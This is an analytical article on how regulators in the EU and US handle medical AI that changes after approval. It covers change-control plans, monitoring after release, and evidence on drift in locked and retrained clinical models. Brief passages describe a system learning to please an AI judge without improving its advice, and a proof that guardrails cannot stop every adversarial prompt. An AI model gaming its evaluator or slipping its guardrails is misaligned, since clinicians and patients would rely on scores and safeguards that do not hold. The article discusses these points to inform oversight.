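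Article 43(4) makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so a company that retrains its model by hand every six months should also be able to avoid a new assessment if it planned the retraining from the start.

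According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and the FDA's plans are the most developed model available. Hogan Lovells expects the exception to cover only gradual changes that leave the system's function and purpose largely intact. The firm also expects future EU guidance to build on guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

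Article 15(4) of the Act adds a duty only for systems that continue to learn. Developers must design them to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. If a cancer detector learns from biopsy results, and doctors mainly biopsy patients it has flagged, the cancers it misses rarely enter its training data, so it receives little correction for those errors. The article sets no numerical limit or test, so a provider and its notified body have to decide which measures are sufficient.

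Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no such exception. Its Annex IX requires makers to tell the notified body about any change to an approved product that may affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether to review the change alone or require a new assessment. A planned update that is exempt under the AI Act could therefore still need a review under the device regulation.

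Two EU advisory groups, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, have tried to close this gap with joint guidance. They recommend that notified bodies not treat planned changes under the AI Act as changes under Annex IX either. Hogan Lovells welcomes this reading but doubts that every notified body will follow it, since the guidance is not binding and the bodies already worry about liability. Amending the device regulation itself would be a firmer solution. Freyer and colleagues describe a reform proposed by the European Commission that would add PCCPs to the regulation.

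The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Until August 2028, makers of medical AI therefore have to work mainly with the older device regulation, under which the notified body decides how to treat each relevant change.

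### How many devices have a plan

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product appears again whenever its maker gets clearance for a new version. Only a small minority have a plan, though estimates vary. Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 of 168 (16.7%) for 2024 alone, 15 of them in radiology, and Innolitics counted 30 of 295 (10%) for 2025.

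These figures are inconsistent, because the two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The 168 devices also seem to be only part of the 2024 total, since 794 devices over three years averages about 265 a year. Some researchers may have missed plans that makers barely mentioned in their public summaries. Even by the highest count, five out of six new devices had no plan.

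Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of an industry conference, describes plans as efficient but says they require more upfront work than an ordinary application. A company that already sells a device has to submit a new application to add a plan. It cannot add one through the FDA's "Special 510(k)", a type of application for changes to a maker's own device, although it can use a Special 510(k) to revise an existing plan. If the company and the FDA cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan, which a company eager to start selling might well do.

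Dabek and colleagues consider the low numbers a "missed opportunity", Eglovitch reports, but many makers may not intend to retrain their models. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that makers of only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported updating them with new data. González and colleagues think companies would update more often if updating were easier, though it is hard to tell whether they would.

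No authorised plan appears to permit automatic learning. Every AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2025 was locked, according to Morgan Lewis. The FDA has been open to continuous learning in principle since at least December 2024, but no public plan shows what guardrails the agency would accept.

### The limits of foresight

The main objection is that a company can only plan for changes it foresees. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate the changes they will need when they apply for approval. On this view, plans work best for mature products with predictable updates and are least useful for products likely to change the most.

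Defenders can reply that this limit makes the plans safe. The FDA has to decide in advance that a changed device will still be safe and effective, and it can only do so for changes that someone has described. One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. If its maker decides to offer it directly to patients, the patients may misread a reassuring result and never see a doctor. The original plan didn't protect against this because nobody had considered it. A plan that allowed any improvement that later seemed sensible would have let the company offer the software to patients anyway. Defenders can also point out that a company whose idea falls outside its plan only has to apply for approval, as it would have without a plan.

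The objection is also weaker than it looks because a plan has to specify the remedy and the test, not predict why a model will fail. The FDA lists observed drift as one possible trigger for retraining. With such a plan, a company could have retrained a score like the US veterans' risk score during the pandemic without having foreseen it. The new sepsis criteria for children would be harder to deal with because the company could not follow a protocol based on the old definition. It would have to apply for approval again just when its model had become outdated.

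A more serious weakness is that a plan protects patients only as well as its acceptance criteria do. González and colleagues note that neither the FDA nor the EU has defined what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. If a new version finds more cancers in women over 50 but fewer in younger women, someone has to decide whether it is better. González and colleagues want makers to settle this before approval, including how to weigh different measures and what to do when some groups gain and others lose. A plan whose criteria covered only the overall average could permit an update that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

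Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes good criteria harder to write. Some developers use a second language model as a "judge" to grade a system's answers and choose between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative devices suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks but does not specify what evidence a change chosen by a judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of every such change. This seems sensible, since a system may learn to get higher scores from its judge without giving better advice.

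The maker of a device built on another company's foundation model cannot describe an update that the supplier has not yet designed. The maker could still plan a fixed set of tests for any replacement model and keep using the old model until the new one passed. This would work only if the FDA accepted such a general description of the change and the supplier kept the old model available long enough.

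## The case for lighter approval and continuous evaluation in use

Advance plans cover only the changes a maker can describe before its device goes on sale. A third approach relies less on what anyone knows at that point. Its supporters would approve a system with less proof than regulators now require, then keep gathering evidence for as long as people use it.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), who are law and business scholars, made an early case for much of this in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, published in *Science*. A regulator that has judged a learning system safe must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also the versions the system will become. They call this the "update problem" and note that it rarely arises for drugs or ordinary devices. They want regulators to ask whether a system is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar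 patients similarly. The second test matters because a model can perform well on average while producing very different risk estimates for two patients with almost the same blood results. They also want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 proposals and doubted the approach that Congress later wrote into law.

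The argument starts from how little a single study can cover. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told a 2024 FDA meeting that the group had 2,000 scanners and that "none of them are the same", according to MedTech Dive. A study at five hospitals can't test a product on all of them, or on scanners that come out later. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a premarket study as a snapshot taken months before launch.

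This is a strong argument for monitoring, but it doesn't show that approval should be lighter. A regulator could require both a full premarket study and lifelong monitoring. Supporters of lighter approval also have to show that some premarket evidence costs more than it is worth. Innolitics argues that companies have to pay for these studies before they earn any revenue, that the expense can bankrupt them, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under such a change, as it openly says. Its point about unpredictable failures is still good, but a premarket study, unlike monitoring, can stop a bad product before it reaches any patient outside the study.

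### Deployment as a continuing trial

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose studying AI systems while they are in use. They criticise the usual "linear" sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it and deploy it. In their alternative, dynamic deployment, the model is one part of a larger system that includes its users, its interface and the work around it. This system keeps changing in response to feedback, and researchers study it throughout in an adaptive clinical trial, whose rules let them alter the trial as results come in.

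Suppose an emergency department wants to try a language model that reads doctors' notes and suggests which patients need a second look before they go home. A trial along these lines could run as follows:

1. The investigators write down what the system consists of, which parts may change and who may change them. They choose an outcome that they can learn quickly, such as a return to hospital within seven days with a problem that the first visit missed.
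2. They run the tool in shadow deployment for a few weeks, so that an obvious failure harms nobody.
3. They switch the tool on for a small, randomly chosen share of patients. The others get usual care.
4. Doctors mark suggestions as useful or wrong, and the developers revise the model using these marks and the patients' outcomes. Each revision goes through a short shadow run first.
5. On dates fixed in advance, an independent committee compares the two groups. It can give the tool to more patients, order a rollback or stop the trial.
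6. If the tool does well, most patients get it. A small random group carries on without it, because otherwise nobody could tell in two years' time whether it still helps.

The committee has to correct for looking at the results more than once. If it used the usual 5% significance level at each of five looks, a useless tool would have about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference in at least one of them. A stricter level of about 1.6% at each look brings the overall chance back to 5%. A trial with no end date also needs a rule for repeated looks, and that rule becomes harder to satisfy as the number of looks grows.

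Dynamic deployment partly answers the objection that a trial of a learning system averages over many versions. The trial is meant to measure the whole system, including how it updates, so the average is the result investigators want. However, a good average can hide a bad version. Suppose usual care misses a serious problem in 2% of patients. The tool cuts this to 1.5% for eleven months of the year, but a faulty update raises it to 4% in the twelfth. The tool's average for the year is about 1.7%, which is still better than usual care. With 300 patients a month in each group, the committee would see about 12 missed problems with the tool and 6 with usual care in the bad month, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

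A trial has an ethics committee, a comparison group and people with the authority to stop it. When a hospital buys a product and the maker monitors it remotely, patients usually have none of these protections. Rosenthal and colleagues' proposal is therefore much more cautious than lighter approval for ordinary sale, although both involve learning from use.

### What the FDA has asked

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the topics included monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. The agency then published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026.

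The paper sorts the functions of these devices by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The levels of independence are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under supervision and acting alone. In the examples that Innolitics reports, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA might want more evidence for functions with higher risk.

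Before release, makers would test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, trained actors playing patients or, in some cases, a prospective study. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might type, so this approach follows medical training, which does not test doctors on every case they might meet.

The paper then raises the central question for this approach. The FDA's device centre is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if makers rely more on monitoring after release. It suggests three tools:

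- periodic re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats the premarket tests and compares the results with the original thresholds;
- review by independent clinicians of a sample of real inputs and outputs;
- monitoring for drift.

The three tools would detect different failures. Re-benchmarking reveals a change in the device but not in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. Clinicians who read real conversations can notice new kinds of patients and misuse, but they will miss rare errors unless they read a great deal. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, reviewers who read 300 a month will see no dangerous advice in about three months out of four. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", meaning other AI systems, could do some of the monitoring.

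The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose any change in policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. A government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive said the paper would inform future guidance. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects formal policy to be months or years away. It notes that the FDA authorised its first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before it had either a statute or guidance on them, so the agency may start making such trades device by device.

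The FDA may also decline to rely on data collected after approval. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing FDA guidance already allows such data to settle remaining questions about whether a device works, but in Lenz's experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to accept this. Political pressure now favours speed, however, and the FDA's announcement links the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting medical products to market faster.

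### When the supplier changes the model

Continuous evaluation has its clearest advantage when a supplier changes its foundation model. According to Covington, the FDA wants to know how device makers could detect and respond to these updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means.

A contract can keep the device maker's product on the same model version until the maker decides to switch, and can require the supplier to give notice of changes. Getting either term depends on bargaining power, and a small device company may have little when negotiating with a large AI laboratory.

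The technical control is to keep testing the software while it is in use. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a supplier that changed its model without warning. If the software always gave the same answer to the same input, a single different answer would reveal the change. Generative models often vary their wording between runs, so the software's maker first has to learn how much the scores move when nothing has changed. A large change would then stand out quickly, but a small one might take weeks of results to confirm, and by then many patients would have used the new model. Nightly testing is therefore a good way to detect changes, but it doesn't adequately replace notice from the supplier.

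The FDA has also suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their products were safe and effective.

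The commitment to announce updates would probably help device makers most, because it would give them time to run their tests before the model changes. But the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Medical devices may be a small part of a developer's business, and the developer loses nothing by leaving the file empty. The file might work better if hospitals and device makers refused to buy models without a completed one.

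### The replies

The 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". Olympus, a device maker, also favoured existing quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, whereas models that update themselves could require special measures. The association's members would save money if the FDA agreed. Its claim about locked models also fits poorly with the evidence, because the performance of the infection model in Michigan and the US veterans' risk score changed while their parameters stayed fixed.

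Hospitals wanted manufacturers to do more monitoring. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for risk-based standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for evaluating AI devices in use. The requirements could range from periodic revalidation to constant surveillance. The AHA said that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position. Both groups have an interest in who does the work and who gets the blame.

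The AHA also came close to endorsing the exchange that the FDA would raise the following year. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the association suggested a detailed monitoring plan could streamline a device's clearance. It argued that the usual route to market limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at once, which may slow adoption and raise costs. Hospitals buy these devices, so they benefit from faster and cheaper clearance as long as someone else does the monitoring.

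Patients' advocates asked for different measurements. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about why their care has changed, and that standard reports seldom record these things. This complicates the case for replacing premarket studies with monitoring, because a maker could track accuracy perfectly and still miss most of the harm Downing describes. Another commenter, the healthcare AI strategist Dan Noyes, who has a chronic illness, wanted makers to tell patients when they update a model.

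The 2026 paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but calls for clear criteria for placing a device on them. The Chamber worries that a small difference in how a company describes its product could greatly change its obligations. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", and asks when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. The Chamber's members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, whose interests conflict over who should be responsible for updates.

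Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals again asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. That is true of the model itself, but a maker can't easily see whether nurses at a particular hospital have stopped checking the model's output.

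Nearly all these organisations say they want a "risk-based" approach, but their positions differ more than the shared phrase suggests. AdvaMed uses it to argue against universal monitoring requirements, while the AHA uses it to ask for new requirements on manufacturers. At an earlier FDA meeting, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) went further than either, calling for mandatory monitoring of generative AI devices and a requirement that manufacturers notify users.

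### What a proof about guardrails shows

A mathematical result may strengthen the case for continuous evaluation. In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a system from, for example, explaining how to make a weapon. An adversarial prompt is an input written to get round them. NIST concludes that organisations should stop treating security as something they can finish before release.

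Vassilev's (2025) proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. Each statement has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. So for any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

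A program could search through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. This program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If *n* is a billion, the number takes about 30 bits, so the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would output a prompt that only long programs can output, which is a contradiction. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length.

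The conclusion about security goes beyond the theorem. The statements that the checker can't verify are about how short a program could produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Some finite sets of rules also don't fail, since a system that refused all prompts would be perfectly secure, though useless. The practical advice is still sound. Vassilev cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly.

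The result has little bearing on whether a medical device is safe and effective in ordinary use. A mammogram reader takes its images from a scanner, and the women being screened aren't trying to defeat it. Its sensitivity depends on how well it recognises their cancers. The theorem doesn't cover drift, calibration or outcomes, so it can't show that a premarket study of sensitivity is out of date. It matters more for a chatbot that gives medical advice, since a user might get it to recommend a dangerous dose, and the FDA's proposed benchmarks include adversarial prompts. Even for such a chatbot, Vassilev's argument supports continued testing and quick repairs, which a strict re-approval rule could delay, but not weaker testing before release.

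### The risk while evidence accumulates

The most serious worry about lighter approval is that patients bear the risk while evidence is collected, and that the evidence may come late or never. Companies have a strong reason to finish a study they need before they can sell a product. They have much less reason once the product is on sale, because the study then costs money and its results can only threaten revenue.

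Past experience with studies required after approval is not encouraging. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Conducted Over the Total Product Life Cycle of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2015) covers 28 devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. The agency required 33 studies after approval, and only six were complete three to five years later. Some of the other 27 were probably long studies that were not yet due, but doctors still used most of these devices for years without the promised results.

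The accelerated approval of drugs is a closer parallel. The FDA lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit if the company confirms the benefit later. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those had passed their original completion date (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*).

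Supporters of continuous evaluation have a fair answer to part of this. Software can record its own inputs and outputs from the first day, whereas a traditional study has to recruit patients and follow them, so data collection need not depend on anyone's willingness to run a study. Regulators can also make it harder to break a promise to collect evidence after approval. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. An equivalent rule for AI could require a working monitoring system on the day of release and let the authorisation lapse if the reports stopped. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas on control after release, so a rule like this might have to come from Congress.

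They can also point out that the present system already exposes patients to untested products. The search that HealthDay reported found almost no evaluations of clinical effectiveness for cleared AI devices, so a modest premarket test followed by real monitoring could be an improvement. But the same finding weakens the case for relaxing approval in exchange for monitoring. If makers already provide so little evidence about patients' outcomes before sale, regulators have little left to give up, and they could simply ask for monitoring on top of the current requirements.

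Releasing a product in stages would limit the damage, but it would also limit what anyone can learn. Suppose 2% of patients normally suffer some serious event, and a faulty tool adds one case per 1,000 patients. If 200 hospitals each use it on 50 patients a day and outcomes take 90 days to arrive, they will have used it on 900,000 patients by then, and about 900 will have been harmed. With five hospitals, about 22 would be harmed. But those hospitals would expect around 450 serious events anyway, give or take about 20 by chance, so they probably wouldn't notice the extra 22. A premarket study of a few thousand patients would miss the problem too. For harms this small, the choice is partly about how many patients should be exposed to a product before anyone can know that it is harming some of them.

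## How much fixed and learning models get worse in use

Whether to freeze a model or let it keep learning depends partly on how soon frozen models become unreliable and whether learning makes models worse. The evidence is more mixed than Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest when they write that clinical models in real use "frequently" deteriorate by a significant amount. Some frozen models have ranked patients about equally well for years, while others failed once their setting changed. Updating has repaired some models and damaged others.

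### The 91% figure

The best-known figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The datasets covered weather in Basel (2), waits for examinations at a hospital's outpatient facilities (4), flight delays at US airports (15) and closing share prices (11).

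To imitate a deployment, the team picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled. They repeated this 20,000 times. They avoided datasets with abrupt changes and kept only pairs of model and dataset in which the model predicted well at the start, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

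The 91% figure is not a failure rate for products, because none of the 128 pairs of models and datasets involved a product, and none predicted anything about a patient's health. The pairs were also far from independent, since four models shared each dataset and 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or the stock market. The figure includes slow declines as well as collapses, and even a doubled error can be tolerable. If its error doubled, a model that began by explaining 90% of the variation would still explain 80%, though one that began at 70% would explain only 40%.

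On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. In other combinations of model and dataset, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, so anyone tracking only the average would have missed the problem.

Strictly speaking, this "aging" is a form of drift, because a locked model's expected error can change only if the inputs or their relation to the outcome change. Vela and colleagues conclude that it is a separate phenomenon, but their experiment instead shows that some models are far more sensitive than others to changes too small to notice on a graph. A maker could run the same test on old data before choosing which model to sell.

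### Locked models that declined

Sepsis alerts rose at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning tool. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the tool flagged 9% of patients a day, and three weeks after, it flagged 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the percentage. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though there were 35% fewer patients.

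Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Staff still had to handle about 400 more alerts a day, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mostly for bacterial infections, not a new virus.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of decline, in a model tested on records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model uses what a nurse records on arrival to estimate how likely a child is to need admission. Adding up the day's probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed. The team had records of 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024. They kept the first year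 for training and ran the model through the next five years in order, as if it had been in use.

The locked version's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but it still ranked the children fairly well. The average error in its bed forecast rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. It predicted too few admissions, especially after COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia in early 2022, so a bed manager who relied on it would have been short of beds most days.

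Overall figures can also hide larger losses in particular groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, changed at one hospital, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The team detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. A developer would have struggled to predict which of these changes would matter.

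### Locked models that held up

In Hong Kong's public hospitals, models trained on older data predicted death in intensive care almost as well as those trained on newer data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports on ten models, each trained on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The 2017 model had an AUROC of 0.878 and the 2008 model had 0.852. The 2013 model performed best.

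Models of suicide risk have often been stable too. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) summarises earlier research on health records. In one set of about 13.1 million later visits, an existing model ranked patients as well as before and stayed well calibrated, and building a new model every year did not consistently help. In another set of 10.8 million visits, a model's performance remained stable for suicide attempts but got slightly worse for deaths.

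Ma and colleagues then tested their own score on US school surveys. They fixed it in 2015 and applied it to surveys up to 2023, with 68,682 students in all. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2017 the reported rate of attempts was about 18% below the predicted rate. The score classifies attempts that students report from the past year rather than predicting future ones, so it is only statistically similar to a clinical tool.

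Even in the same service, two models' performance can change differently over time. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* applied two models to data from later years of an online therapy programme. The model predicting who would finish kept its modest ability to rank patients, but the model predicting who would drop out early got worse. By the Brier score, the dropout model was no better than giving every patient the average risk.

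Several of these stable results concern only how well the models rank patients by risk. The Hong Kong comparison assessed the mortality models by AUROC, which would not reveal a loss of calibration like the one in Perth. Sensitivity can also fall while AUROC stays steady. In *From data to decisions*, the AUROC of a model predicting deaths from burns went from 0.966 to 0.948 on later patients, while its sensitivity dropped from 78% to 68%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the later sensitivity runs from 53% to 80%, so the drop could be due to chance.

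Some errors that look like ageing may also have been present from the start. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. The model ranked their risk well (AUROC 0.88), but its calibration slope was 0.58, where 1 is ideal, so the gap between its high and low predictions was too wide. The later patients closely resembled the earlier ones, and a low slope is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data. The model was therefore probably badly calibrated when it was finished.

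Most of the sharp declines coincide with the pandemic, so they are good evidence of what a shock can do to a locked model, but not of how much a model declines in an ordinary year. Performance can also hold up through a shock, as the Michigan infection model's ranking did.

### What updating gains

The Perth simulation is the most direct comparison of update schedules. Williams and colleagues ran the same kind of model with nine retraining intervals and once with no retraining. The averages over five years for six of these were:

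| Retraining | AUROC | Error in bed forecast (beds a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Weekly retraining kept the bed forecast accurate. By 2024 the weekly version's error was 1.8 beds, compared with 10.6 for the locked version. Monthly retraining did about as well with a quarter of the computing. Williams and colleagues call the monthly schedule non-inferior, but they found only that it did not differ significantly from the weekly one, which is weaker evidence than non-inferiority requires.

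The reported errors look too small. With 187 visits a day and the weekly model's Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated forecast should be off by about 3.7 beds on a typical day by chance alone. The team may have let overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each week before averaging. The ranking of the schedules should still hold, because the team used the same calculation for all of them.

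The model retrained weekly still had an error of 5.0 beds in its worst quarter, the third of 2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day. The simulation also had two advantages that many clinical models lack. Hospitals know very soon whether a child was admitted, and nobody acted on the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect the data used for retraining.

The schedules differed much more in the bed forecast than in the AUROC, which suggests that recalibration, a much simpler repair than retraining, might have been enough. Recalibration keeps a model's ranking of patients and adjusts only the probabilities. The simplest form shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. For example, a shift that corrected Ma and colleagues' score in 2017 would turn a predicted 20% into about 16%. The Perth team tested only full retraining, so nobody knows how much of its benefit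 monthly recalibration would have delivered.

Other studies suggest that fixed models could get much worse. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. For the main 28-day survival score, every updating method made the gap about ten percentage points smaller than it was without updates. The AUROC was similar whichever method they used, and changing a single number worked almost as well as the recalibration they finally chose.

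*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* found that a model in live use was miscalibrated in the first five months. After the researchers recalibrated it on data from those months, its predictions over the next five no longer differed significantly from good calibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested, and depended least on how often people updated the model or how much past data they used. However, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that no single method was best across earlier studies, and that the choice depended on factors such as the amount of new data and how common the outcome was.

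When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes completely, shifting a model's predicted probabilities cannot help. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre reorganised its staff, models trained on the earliest calls had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 on the latest ones, which is worse than guessing. Models trained on newer calls reached 0.72 to 0.77. One of the old models reached 0.715, nearly as high as the models trained on newer calls, once the researchers gave it operational data as extra inputs.

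### When updating makes a model worse

Small samples are the most common danger when updating a model. Ma and colleagues updated the 2015 score in different ways, using random samples of students from each later survey. When they re-estimated the whole score from 250 students, its AUROC fell by about 0.04, more than the Hong Kong model lost over nine years. A typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 reported suicide attempts, far too few to estimate the weights of 14 predictors. Shifting only the average predicted risk beat re-estimating the whole score in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

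The simple repair was more reliable with more data. It met the team's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples mostly added noise. A company that retrains on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model needs it, risks adding such noise each time.

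Subasri and colleagues found a benefit and two kinds of harm in the same Toronto data. They simulated a model in use from March 2019 to August 2020, updating it whenever a statistical test detected a shift in the inputs. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals and better than a locked model during the pandemic. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44, which is hard to believe. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups the paper describes, so a locked version 0.44 below the updated one would probably have ranked patients worse than chance. A misplaced decimal point could explain the figure. The team also tried many update settings, apparently over the same months in which they measured the gain, which would make the best setting look better than it was.

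Longer training on recent patients led to catastrophic forgetting. Adding more and more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals, whose patients differ. A company that serves both kinds of hospital and retrains on whatever data arrives could therefore improve its product for some customers while making it worse for others. Average performance might even rise if most of the new patients came from community hospitals.

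### ChatGPT's flattering update

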